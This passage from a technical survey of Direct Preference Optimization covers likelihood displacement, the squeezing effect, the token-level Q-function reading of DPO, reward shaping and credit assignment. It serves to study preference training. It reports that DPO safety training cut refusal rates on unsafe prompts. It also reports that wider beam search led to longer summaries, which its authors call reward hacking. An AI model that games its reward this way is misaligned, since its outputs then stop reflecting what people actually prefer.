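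The fall at one shared token is small compared with the rise at the first diverging token, which is 0.7 if $p_c$ is 0.6 and $p_r$ is 0.3. But 23 shared tokens with the same fall would cancel that rise. In this model, a longer shared ending makes the probability of the chosen response fall further.

One experiment trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. The log-probability of the chosen response rose only when each response was a single word, "Positive" or "Negative". It fell when both responses continued with "sentiment", and fell further when they continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients for "positive" and "negative" had a negative inner product, while the gradients for some of the words shared by both responses were almost parallel. Some later variants of DPO therefore weight tokens by how their gradients align, or mask common words, which are likely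 to occur in both responses.

The experiment supports the pattern but not the exact threshold. In the runs with shared endings, the chosen response's probability fell even though the inner product stayed below the level at which that fall should begin. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the first-order approximation was too loose.

### Likelihood displacement from a single token

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named the fall in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement". They call it benign if the probability moves to responses that are about as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

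In their simplest experiment, the model reads a statement and answers with one token whether it agrees, so there are no later tokens. They fine-tuned three models on the chosen tokens for one epoch and then trained each with DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest falls, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Chosen token's probability | Some tokens that gained |
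|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | yes (other spellings) |

Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" made it more likely to answer "Yes". The shift in the last row is harmless because the probability moved to other ways of writing the chosen answer.

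The two tokens have the same context here, so free logits would have made the chosen token rise. But a language model's logits are not free. The network turns the context into a list of numbers $h$, the hidden state, and each vocabulary token $v$ has a vector $W_v$, its unembedding. The token's logit is the inner product of the two. For one pair of single tokens, Razin and colleagues proved that the chosen log-probability changes at a rate proportional to

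$$\Big\langle W_c - \sum_v p_v W_v,\; W_c - W_r\Big\rangle + (1 - p_c + p_r)\,\|h\|^2$$

The second term comes from training the unembeddings. Each token has its own, so this term behaves as in the free-logit case and always raises the chosen token's logit. The first term comes from training the hidden state, which the whole vocabulary shares. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction $W_c - W_r$, which raises the logit of every token whose unembedding has a positive dot product with that direction. The first term can be negative, especially if the chosen and rejected tokens have similar unembeddings.

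A toy model whose hidden state is a single number shows how updating one token changes others. The unembeddings are 1 for "No", 2 for "Never" and −2 for "Yes", and the hidden state starts at 0, so all three tokens are equally likely. To train the model to prefer "No" to "Never", DPO moves the hidden state in the direction 1 − 2 = −1. The table compares a step of 0.1 in that direction with an update to free logits, which raises the logit of "No" by 0.1 and lowers that of "Never" by 0.1.

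| Token | Before | After, free logits | After, shared hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 0.333 | 0.367 | 0.307 |
| Never (rejected) | 0.333 | 0.301 | 0.278 |
| Yes | 0.333 | 0.332 | 0.415 |

In both cases, "No" becomes more likely relative to "Never", so the loss falls. When the tokens share a hidden state, the smallest change that moves it away from "Never" also moves it toward "Yes".

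Pairs from other prompts can add to the fall. A pair that rejects the token chosen here can do this, but so can a pair of two unrelated tokens. For example, if "Yes" is chosen and "Maybe" is rejected on another prompt, training on that pair lowers the probability of "No" on this prompt whenever the two prompts have similar hidden states and the model gives "Yes" a higher probability than "Maybe" here.

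### Longer responses and hidden states

In longer responses, the hidden states at all the positions interact. Razin and colleagues simplified the analysis by treating each hidden state as a separate trainable parameter. They found that the chosen response's change then depends on inner products between hidden states, each multiplied by a coefficient between −2 and 2. In the models and datasets they checked, these coefficients were mostly positive. Setting them all to 1 gives their measure of similarity, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

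$$\text{CHES} = \langle S_w, S_l\rangle - \|S_w\|^2$$

Here $S_w$ is the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts the chosen response's tokens, and $S_l$ is the same sum for the rejected response. The formula has the same form as the entanglement condition, with summed hidden states in place of gradients. A high score predicts that the chosen response's probability will fall. Computing the score requires only one pass through the data and no training.

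To test the score, they sorted UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by it and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The probability of the chosen responses rose in low-scoring groups, and as the score increased, it consistently shifted toward larger falls. Neither the number of edits between the two responses nor the similarity of their final hidden states predicted the fall. But part of the score's success may be due to length. For Llama-3-8B, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden states were positive, so a longer rejected response tends to raise the score, and high-scoring pairs often had longer rejected responses.

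The most serious result is that safety training with DPO can make a model refuse unsafe prompts less often. Razin and colleagues had each model generate two answers to each unsafe prompt, labeled refusals as better, and trained the model on its own pairs with DPO. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. After training, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Refusal rates fell similarly on test prompts. The training aimed only to make the models refuse, so a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the drop.

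Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores prevented the drop. Adding supervised training on the chosen responses also prevented it, but filtering raised refusal rates more. The theory gives a formula for where the probability goes in long responses, but Razin and colleagues could not say in general which responses will gain probability.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland offer an answer. On its own, the downward push on a rejected token lowers that token's logit by $1 - p_r$ and raises every other token's logit by that other token's probability, with both changes multiplied by the step size. The likeliest of the other tokens therefore gets the largest increase. Suppose four tokens have the probabilities in the first column and the step size is 1.

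| Token | Start | Downward push only | With the chosen token's push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest | 0.900 | 0.957 | 0.821 |
| Chosen | 0.060 | 0.028 | 0.149 |
| Other | 0.030 | 0.013 | 0.027 |
| Rejected | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

With the downward push alone, the rejected token loses less than 0.01 in probability, but the most likely token gains almost 0.06, mostly from other tokens. This is the squeezing effect. For a simple softmax classifier, Ren and Sutherland proved that the most likely token other than the rejected one always gains. The other tokens lose the most when the distribution is concentrated and the rejected token is already unlikely. If all tokens are equally likely, the probability lost by the rejected token spreads evenly over the others.

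They looked for the effect in Pythia and Qwen models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 preference pairs from each of two datasets. At each position in the chosen response, they recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely next token. Over eight epochs of DPO, the sum of these log-probabilities rose from −113 to −63, while the other responses they tracked lost probability. They suggest that this concentration of probability on the most likely tokens could explain why models repeat phrases after preference training.

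As a remedy, they fine-tuned a model on both chosen and rejected responses before DPO, to make the rejected ones less unlikely. After four epochs of DPO, GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred this model's answers to the standard version's in 69% of comparisons, and Claude 3 Haiku did in 60%. Before DPO, the model had won only about 47%. The remedy also doubles the number of fine-tuning examples, so less squeezing may not be the only reason for the gain.

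The last column of the table shows the main objection, which is that when the chosen token has the same context as the rejected one, its upward push cancels the squeeze and it gains probability. Razin and colleagues proved that displacement cannot occur in the setting that Ren and Sutherland analyzed, one prompt with single-token answers and a fixed hidden state. Ren and Sutherland accept that the pushes cancel when the contexts are identical, but argue that squeezing dominates when the contexts are dissimilar, as they can be after the responses diverge.

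### The expected-KL explanation

Rafailov and colleagues argue that falling likelihoods are to be expected from the mathematics of DPO. At any position, the average implicit token reward over tokens drawn from the reference model is

$$\mathbb{E}_{v \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi(v)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

The average is therefore zero at the start of training and negative once the two models differ. The same holds for whole responses. In the earlier toy example with two responses, the log-ratios of 0.566 and −1.434 average −0.434, so the average reward is −0.217.

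But the better response in that case rose from 0.5 to 0.881. As Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge, the average can fall without the chosen response falling. They add that developers often make the reference model by fine-tuning on the chosen responses. If the reference model reproduces the distribution of those responses, the average over its responses is also the average over chosen responses, so the chosen reward must fall. Fine-tuning on a finite dataset reproduces that distribution only approximately.

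Their experiment fits the argument. When they fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B on Reddit summaries before DPO, the implicit rewards of both the chosen and rejected responses declined. Without that fine-tuning, the chosen responses' rewards stayed above zero.

### What each explanation predicts

Gradient entanglement describes, to first order, any fall in the chosen response's probability, whatever causes the gradients to align. The other three accounts make more specific predictions.

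| Explanation | The chosen response falls when | The probability goes to |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding geometry | The two responses have similar unembeddings or hidden states | Tokens aligned with the chosen unembedding minus the rejected one |
| Squeezing | The rejected response is unlikely and its contexts differ from the chosen ones | The token that was already likeliest |
| Expected KL | The reference model was fine-tuned on the chosen responses | Responses outside the dataset |

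The single-token experiments favor embedding geometry over squeezing, because the chosen token's probability fell even though the contexts were identical. Squeezing also has trouble explaining the refusal experiments. Both answers came from the model being trained, so the rejected ones should have been fairly likely, which should have kept squeezing weak, yet refusals declined sharply.

Fine-tuning before DPO affects the fall in probabilities, but the fall can also occur without it. Razin and colleagues found displacement in base models without this fine-tuning, and the models that Yuan and colleagues trained on Reddit summaries had no fine-tuning on the chosen summaries either. Squeezing can also explain the effect of fine-tuning. Longer fine-tuning makes the model's predictions more concentrated, and Ren and Sutherland found that probabilities then fell faster during DPO.

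In *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the log-probability of the chosen response rises slowly and then falls, while that of the rejected response falls throughout. *ACPO* (2026) shows a similar curve for a model that handles images and text, with a marked decline after step 1,000. Squeezing may explain the delayed fall, since *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) notes that the effect gets stronger as training makes the rejected response less likely. The expected-KL identity does not predict an initial rise.

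Other follow-ups refine the squeezing account. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes the squeezing effect to easy pairs, where the pair factor does not shrink the rejected response's gradient enough. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes it to errors that grow rapidly in directions where the loss curves sharply, and proposes penalizing that curvature during optimization.

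*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives a different rule. DPO raises a response's probability if its true chance of winning a comparison is higher than the model's implicit rewards imply. If a response wins 70% of its comparisons but the model currently implies 80%, DPO will therefore lower its probability, which would correct the overestimate.

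No remedy has fully solved displacement, the fall in the chosen response's probability during training. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for replacements for the KL divergence that would prevent it. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still calls displacement a critical issue for DPO and its variants. It looks for small perturbations of the model that raise the probability of the chosen response and lower that of the rejected one.

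Most of these studies track whole responses, which can hide how unevenly the fall is distributed across tokens. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* examined single tokens in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after DPO. Most log-ratios were between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest one in a response was typically around −10, making that token about 22,000 times less likely than before. Offsetting one such token would take 100 others with log-ratios of +0.1 each. The paper's remedy penalizes changes in the combined length-normalized probability of the two responses. It moved the extreme values toward zero and left the overall distribution largely unchanged.

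## The language model as a token-level Q-function

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO a second time, treating each token as a separate decision, and arrived at exactly the same loss. In this derivation, a token's log-ratio, which so far has been only one term in a sum, has its own meaning. Multiplied by β, it measures how much the token changes the prospects of the response.

### Writing as a series of decisions

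A Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual mathematical model for a series of decisions. It consists of states, actions, a rule that determines the next state, and a reward for each action. In the token-level version, the state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action $a_t$ is the next token, and the next state $s_{t+1}$ is $s_t$ with that token added. The process ends at an end-of-response token, and no reward follows it.

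In this unusually simple MDP, the current text and the next token fully determine the next state. For example, adding "12" to "The total is" always gives "The total is 12". No state recurs, because each token makes the text longer. The possible texts therefore form a tree, with the prompt at the root and the complete responses at the leaves.

The reward $r(s_t,a_t)$ can arrive anywhere in the response. An outcome reward arrives only at the final token, while a dense reward can give or take something at every token. In both cases, the Bradley-Terry model compares totals:

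$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{t \in y_w} r(s_t,a_t) - \sum_{t \in y_l} r(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

Conventional RLHF already trains its policy in this setting, and Rafailov and colleagues wanted to derive DPO there too.

### The soft-optimal policy

In token form, the RLHF objective is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t) - \beta \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

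The last two terms, averaged over the policy's own responses, are the KL penalty. Let $V^*(s)$ be the best expected total from state $s$ onward. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the best expected total once the policy has chosen token $a$ in that state, including the reference term for $a$ but not the policy term. The policy's task at each state is then to maximize the average of $Q^*(s,a) - \beta \log \pi(a \mid s)$. This has the same form as the earlier choice among whole responses, and the same algebra solves it:

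$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{(Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s))/\beta}, \qquad V^*(s) = \beta \log \sum_a e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}$$

The value is a log-sum-exp of the Q-values, which is a smoothed maximum. If two tokens have Q-values of 2 and 0, the value is 2.127 when β is 1, and almost exactly 2 when β is 0.1. The policy is called soft-optimal because it favors tokens with high Q-values without always choosing the best one.

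The Bellman equation links each token to what comes after it:

$$Q^*(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t) + V^*(s_{t+1})$$

The last term is zero when the response is complete. In principle, one could compute every value by starting at the complete responses and working back to the prompt, but the number of responses grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ sequences of ten tokens. DPO avoids this computation by solving the equation for the reward in terms of the policy.

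### Recovering the DPO loss

Solving the Bellman equation for the reward and adding up over a response of $T$ tokens gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[Q^*(s_t,a_t) - \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t) - V^*(s_{t+1})\big]$$

In a response of three tokens, the subtracted values are $V^*(s_1)$, $V^*(s_2)$ and $V^*(s_3)$, and the last of these is zero because the response is complete. Adding and subtracting $V^*(s_0)$ lets us pair each Q-value with the value of its own state, with one $V^*(s_0)$ left over. The formula for the soft-optimal policy turns each difference $Q^*(s_t,a_t) - V^*(s_t)$ into $\beta \log \pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)$, so

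$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) = V^*(s_0) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The leftover value depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the comparison, just as $\beta \log Z(x)$ did in the original derivation. The remaining steps are unchanged and give the DPO loss in its token form. *2D-DPO* (2024) works through the same steps in its appendix.

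These steps do not require the reward to arrive at the end, so the same loss is also correct for dense rewards, provided that preferences depend on their total.

### One reward for each Q-function

The derivation relies on a lemma that, in the token-level MDP, every reward function has exactly one optimal Q-function and every Q-function is optimal for exactly one reward function (a bijection).

The optimal Q-function determines the reward at each token, because the values follow from the Q-function and the Bellman equation then gives the reward. Two different reward functions also cannot have the same optimal Q-function. If they did, we could work back from the complete responses toward the prompt until we reached a token whose two rewards differ. All later rewards are identical, so the next state has the same value under both reward functions. The Q-values at this token must then differ,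 which contradicts the assumption. This argument requires the states to form a tree, because an MDP where states can recur may have no end from which to start. Earlier versions of this correspondence between rewards and Q-functions required discounting later rewards, which RLHF typically does not do.

Rafailov and colleagues conclude that a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. With an ordinary softmax, the Q-values are β times the logits. This is true even of a language model that has never been trained on preferences. DPO adjusts the Q-function until the reward it implies fits the preference data.

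The logits contain slightly more information than the policy. Adding 3 to every logit at one state changes none of the probabilities but raises every Q-value at that state by 3β. The implied reward rises by 3β for each token chosen at that state and falls by 3β for the token that leads into it, so the total reward along any path through the state stays the same.

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) derive the same correspondence in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, using the chain rule of probability, which splits a response's probability into token probabilities. They start with a distribution over whole responses in which each response's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward. Splitting this distribution into next-token probabilities produces the soft Bellman equation. They also checked the correspondence on synthetic language models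 small enough to compute exactly, and its formula converted one kind of model's scores into the other's.

### The log-ratio as an advantage

Combining the Bellman equation with the formula for the policy gives the central identity:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

The left side, the implicit token reward, equals the token's own reward plus the change in value that the token causes. A token with no reward of its own can still have a positive implicit reward if it leads to a state from which high rewards are more likely.

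Reinforcement learning researchers call the gain from an action its advantage, defined as the Q-value minus the state's value. Whether the identity above is an advantage depends on whether the Q-function includes the reference term. Rafailov and colleagues include it in $Q^*$, so $Q^* - V^*$ equals $\beta \log \pi^*$, which is never positive and isn't the implicit token reward. The identity is an advantage if the Q-function leaves the reference term out, so that $Q(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1})$. *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses this version, with the reference model as a separate factor in the policy. $V^*$ is the same in both versions.

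### An example with two tokens

Suppose each response has two tokens, each either A or B, and the reference model gives both options a probability of 0.5 at each step. Let β be 1. A response that starts with A gets a reward of 2 at its final token, and a response that starts with B gets 0.

After a first A, the reward of 2 is certain, so the value is 2. After a first B, the value is 0. The value at the prompt is $\log(0.5\,e^2 + 0.5\,e^0)$, or 1.434. The identity then gives the implicit rewards:

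| Token | Actual reward | Value before | Value after | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token A | 0 | 1.434 | 2 | +0.566 |
| First token B | 0 | 1.434 | 0 | −1.434 |
| Second token, after A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Second token, after B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The actual reward arrives at the second token, but the implicit reward is at the first, which determined the outcome. The soft-optimal policy gives A a probability of 0.881 as the first token, so the log-ratio there is $\log(0.881/0.5) \approx 0.566$. The policy leaves the second token's probability at 0.5.

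If only AA earns the reward of 2, both tokens matter. The value is now 0.955 at the prompt and 1.434 after a first A. The first A has an implicit reward of +0.479 because the reward is still possible after it. If the next token is A, its implicit reward is +0.566, and if it is B, −1.434. The implicit rewards in each of the other three responses sum to −0.955, the same total for all three because they all earn nothing.

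The reference model affects how credit is distributed across tokens. Suppose an answer about the length of a marathon has reached the number, and the only candidates are "42", which earns a reward of 2, and "52", which earns 0. If the reference model gives "52" a probability of 0.1, the value just before the number is 1.910, so "52" has an implicit reward of −1.910. If the reference model gives "52" a probability of 0.9, the value before the number is only 0.494, and the implicit reward of "52" is −0.494. In the second case, the earlier words may carry part of the penalty. Even a perfectly trained model can therefore have only a small negative implicit reward on the token that a reader would mark as the error.

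### Different rewards with the same preferences

The implicit rewards in the first example are not the rewards that generated the preferences. This is a case of reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to make a task easier to learn. Shaping is safe if the extra reward is the change in some function $\Phi$ of the state, which researchers call a potential:

$$r'(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

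Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this change leaves the optimal policy the same, and that other kinds of added reward may produce worse policies unless one knows more about the MDP.

Over a complete response, the added terms telescope to $\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. If the potential is zero at the end of every response, the total reward of every response to a prompt shifts by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, and the preference probabilities do not change. Setting the potential to $V^*$ gives the implicit token reward. The table shows four reward functions that give identical preferences in the first example.

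| Reward function | First A | Token after A | First B | Token after B | A total minus B total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid at the end | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Paid at once | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Overpaid, then corrected | 5 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Implicit | 0.566 | 0 | −1.434 | 0 | 2 |

No number of comparisons between complete responses can distinguish these rows. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) studied this kind of ambiguity for several sources of data in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They point out that it is harmless when every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended application. All four rows have the same soft-optimal policy, so by this standard the ambiguity is harmless for someone who only wants the policy, but it matters to anyone who uses token rewards to explain why annotators preferred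 a response.

DPO always returns the last row because the probabilities of the next token must add up to 1. At each state, the average of $e^{\text{implicit reward}/\beta}$ under the reference model must therefore be 1. In the example, 0.5 × 1.762 + 0.5 × 0.238 = 1. Given the reference model and β, exact preferences over all complete responses then determine every implicit token reward. But DPO returns this row rather than the others because of the constraint on probabilities, not because of the annotators' preferences.

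### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Theorem 1 of Rafailov and colleagues states this result in general form. Take any reference model and any positive β. Every class of rewards that agree on preferences under the Bradley-Terry model then contains a member of the form

$$r(s,a) = \beta \log \pi(a \mid s) - \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)$$

for some policy $\pi$. DPO's restriction to log-ratios therefore rules out no pattern of preferences that a dense reward could produce. The theorem also covers the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to rankings.

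The guarantee holds only if both responses start from the same prompt, so that the two values of $V^*(s_0)$ cancel, and both are complete, with a value of zero at the end. If annotators in the first example saw only the first token and judged it by the reward received so far, they would be indifferent between A and B, and DPO would learn nothing from their labels.

Theorem 1 concerns what a policy can represent, but which policy DPO finds depends on the training data. Suppose the dataset compares only AA with BB, and annotators prefer AA 88% of the time. The policy from the first example fits these data perfectly, but so does one that keeps the probability of A at 0.5 for the first token and raises it to 0.881 for the second, whichever token came first. This policy puts all the credit on the second token, which had no effect on the preference. Comparing AA with AB would expose the error,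 because annotators would be indifferent, while the policy implies that they would prefer AA 88% of the time.

The theorem also assumes a policy that can take any form. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) notes that a policy with a fixed set of parameters can express only some reward functions as implicit rewards. Blondel and colleagues say their own result is likewise exact only if the model can assign any score to any token in any context. A real model must score the current token and estimate the value of everything that could follow, using only the text so far. They show that when β is 1, the resulting KL divergence from the ideal distribution is at most twice the maximum response length times the largest error in any Q-value. With 100 tokens and a largest error of 0.01, the bound is 2, which is too loose to guarantee much about long responses.

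During training, the policy is always soft-optimal for the reward it currently implies, but that reward keeps changing. *Se-DPO* (2026), a method that starts from the implicit token reward, tracked the reward's absolute size at each token. The ranking of tokens by this size moved closer to the final ranking as training went on, but the top 20% of tokens overlapped only partly with the final top 20%. The Q-function need not increase during training, although one might expect it to in a reinforcement learning algorithm. DPO changes the reward to fit the data, and the policy changes with it, so Rafailov and colleagues do not predict whether the implied values should rise or fall.

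### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

The difference between an advantage and a reward matters when someone uses the implicit token rewards for another purpose. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, examined the mistake of treating an advantage as a reward in general reinforcement learning. Most algorithms that learn from preferences assume that people compare two pieces of behavior by the reward collected in each, called the partial return. Knox and colleagues think people are more likely to judge by regret, the amount by which each decision fell short of the best available one. In one of their illustrations, two short paths both lose 2 points, but one is optimal and the other has a regret of 4. People who judged by partial return would have no preference between them.

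If people judge by regret and the algorithm assumes they judge by partial return, the algorithm learns approximately the optimal advantage function and then treats it as a reward. Knox and colleagues found this surprisingly harmless. Using the exact advantage as a reward preserves the optimal policies, because the best action in every state has an advantage of zero and no action has a positive advantage. It also speeds up learning, since the immediate reward already contains the information needed to act well. But this further learning is unnecessary, because one could just choose the action with the highest advantage.

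If errors in the learned advantage make the highest advantage in some states nonzero, the policy may seek or avoid the end of the task. Whether it does depends on whether it can gain reward by looping. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 tests on small grid worlds. The two ways of using the learned function performed differently in 75 of them, and this explanation correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of those 75.

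Text has no loops, so a language model cannot fail in exactly this way. Adding a constant to every token's reward would be a related error, since it would favor long or short responses. DPO's implicit rewards cannot include such a constant because their average is constrained. They also differ from the advantages that Knox and colleagues study, which come from a policy that always takes the best action. In the first example, those advantages would be 0 for a first A and −2 for a first B, while DPO's are +0.566 and −1.434.

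Partial return and regret predict the same preferences between two complete responses to the same prompt. A DPO dataset therefore cannot show which of the two the annotators used, and DPO does not depend on which one it was. The difference matters when implicit rewards are summed over only part of a response. In the first example, the sum for A after one token is +0.566, although no reward has been earned yet. The sum includes a forecast of the rest of the response, so it is not the reward earned so far.

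### Whether the derivation adds anything

The token-level derivation doesn't change DPO's loss, gradient or trained model, so a critic can reasonably call it a redescription of DPO. Lambert counts DPO among the methods with sequence-level objectives. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) likewise places DPO entirely within the bandit setting, while accepting that one can theoretically recast it as a token-level MDP. Wang and colleagues give the derivation more weight, saying it makes credit assignment explicit. The work of Blondel and colleagues strengthens the critic's case, because if the soft Bellman equation follows from the chain rule, satisfying it is not specific to DPO.

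Rafailov and colleagues reply that the reading leads to useful predictions. One is that the log-ratios of a trained model should mark the tokens responsible for a preference, which is a separate empirical question. Another concerns search. Several methods improve a model's answers by exploring many partial responses and keeping the most promising ones, and they usually train a separate value model to judge which those are. For a partial response of $K+1$ tokens, such a search would maximize the left side of this equation:

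$$\sum_{t=0}^{K}\big[r(s_t,a_t) + \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)\big] + V^*(s_{K+1}) = V^*(s_0) + \beta \sum_{t=0}^{K} \log \pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The two sides are equal by the advantage identity. The prompt fixes $V^*(s_0)$, so the best partial response is the one most probable under the soft-optimal policy, and the search needs no value model.

For complete responses, the original formula for $\pi^*$ already implies this. The token-level version shows that the probability of a partial response also includes the value of its future. In the first example, neither A nor B has received any reward after one token, but their log-probabilities are −0.127 and −2.127. The difference of 2 equals the difference between their values.

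### The beam-search experiment

In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues tested this with beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial responses, extends each by one token, and again keeps the most probable. As in their work on falling likelihoods, they trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on the TL;DR dataset of Reddit summaries, using three values of β. GPT-4 then compared the model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the preferred summaries in the dataset.

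Keeping five beams instead of one raised the win rate by 10 to 15 points, similar to the gains others had reported for search with a trained value model. With more than five beams, the win rate fell and the summaries became much longer. Rafailov and colleagues interpret this as a form of reward hacking. The decline is probably real, since GPT-4 tends to favor longer answers and still chose these less often.

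The experiment shows that the search can work without a value model, but it is weak evidence for the Q-function reading. It tested only models trained with DPO, so we can't tell how much the same search would have improved the reference model. Beam search also favors probable text in any language model. And the search solves a slightly different problem from RLHF, since it looks for a single best response, while the soft-optimal policy spreads its probability over many. In the first example, a search would always choose A first, but the policy chooses B 12% of the time.

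The reading also gives a new account of proxy tuning, a way to steer one model with another during text generation. At each step, the method multiplies the main model's token probabilities by a power of the ratio between a tuned model's probabilities and its reference model's. In the derivation, this ratio gives the tuned model's estimate of each token's advantage. If the main model gives A a probability of 0.2 and B a probability of 0.8, multiplying by the ratios from the first example (1.762 and 0.238) and rescaling raises the probability of A to 0.65. *Q-SFT* goes further by introducing a training algorithm in which the token probabilities themselves represent Q-values.

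### Q-functions may be harder to learn

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) provides a more demanding test. If DPO learns a Q-function, its task is harder than that of a reward model that gives the whole response one score. In the second version of the A and B example, a reward model only needs to recognize AA, while a Q-function must also represent the value of a first A, which depends on everything that could follow. For long responses, the difference in difficulty could be large.

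Swamy and colleagues trained three kinds of reward model on TL;DR with Pythia models, using the same data and starting point. One gave a single score to the complete summary, one added up the policy's token log-probabilities, and one added up DPO's log-ratios. The single-score model was the most accurate on held-out preferences, followed by the sum of log-probabilities and then DPO. When each model picked the best of many generated summaries, the win rates followed the same order. The drop from a single score to a sum over tokens is the one relevant to the Q-function reading. The further drop with DPO involves the reference model.

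If the same idea is right, the gap should close for very short responses, because with a single token the Q-function and the reward are the same. Swamy and colleagues tested this by comparing ordinary DPO with an online version, which generates 25 responses to each prompt, ranks them with a single-score reward model, and trains on the best and the worst. The online version beat ordinary DPO by about 10 to 12 points on ordinary summaries. On two-word summaries, its advantage was at most about one point.

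This fits the Q-function reading better than a pure bandit account, in which response length doesn't matter. Two-word summaries also leave less room for improvement of any kind, which could narrow the gap by itself. But Swamy and colleagues similarly found no improvement from online training on summaries of normal length when they replaced the preference labels with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a human-written summary. Scoring a summary this way requires knowing the human-written text, and anyone who knows that text can also write a perfect answer, so the reward is about as hard to learn as the policy.

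## Whether the implicit token rewards find the right tokens

If a DPO-trained model assigns credit correctly, its implicit token rewards should be clearly lower at the error in a rejected response than at the harmless words around it. The token-level derivation makes this possible but does not guarantee it, because preference data constrain the total reward of each response far more tightly than the reward of any one token.

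### A finite dataset fixes only sums

As the previous section explained, exact preferences over all complete responses would determine how the credit is split, because the probabilities of complete responses determine those of their tokens. Real datasets are far less complete. For a pair of 100-token responses, the loss depends on a single number calculated from 200 log-ratios. A second pair adds one more number but up to 200 more log-ratios, because almost every context is new after the first few words. A very flexible model could therefore fit the whole dataset with the credit placed almost anywhere.

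Gradient descent still arrives at one split, and token confidence strongly affects which one. In the marathon pair, the push at the logits was seven times as large for the harmless "long" (confidence 0.3) as for the error "52" (confidence 0.9). The changes in log-probability can differ even more. If each context has its own freely adjustable logits, one small step changes a token's log-probability in proportion to the sum of the squared entries of its logit gradient. That sum is 0.02 for "52" if it has one alternative token, and 0.74 for "long" if it has two, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3. The log-probability of "long" therefore falls 37 times as fast as that of "52", and anyone reading the token rewards at this point would wrongly conclude that the annotator disliked the word "long".

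Other pairs can correct this, but only if they separate the error from whatever usually accompanies it. A theorem by Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, shows how. It assumes that each token's reward is a linear function of known features $\phi$. The uncertainty about a token's reward is then proportional to

$$\sqrt{\phi^\top \Sigma^{-1} \phi}, \qquad \Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_{\text{pairs}} d\,d^\top$$

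where $d$ is the chosen response's total features minus the rejected response's, and $\lambda$ is a small constant. Only totals over whole responses enter $\Sigma$.

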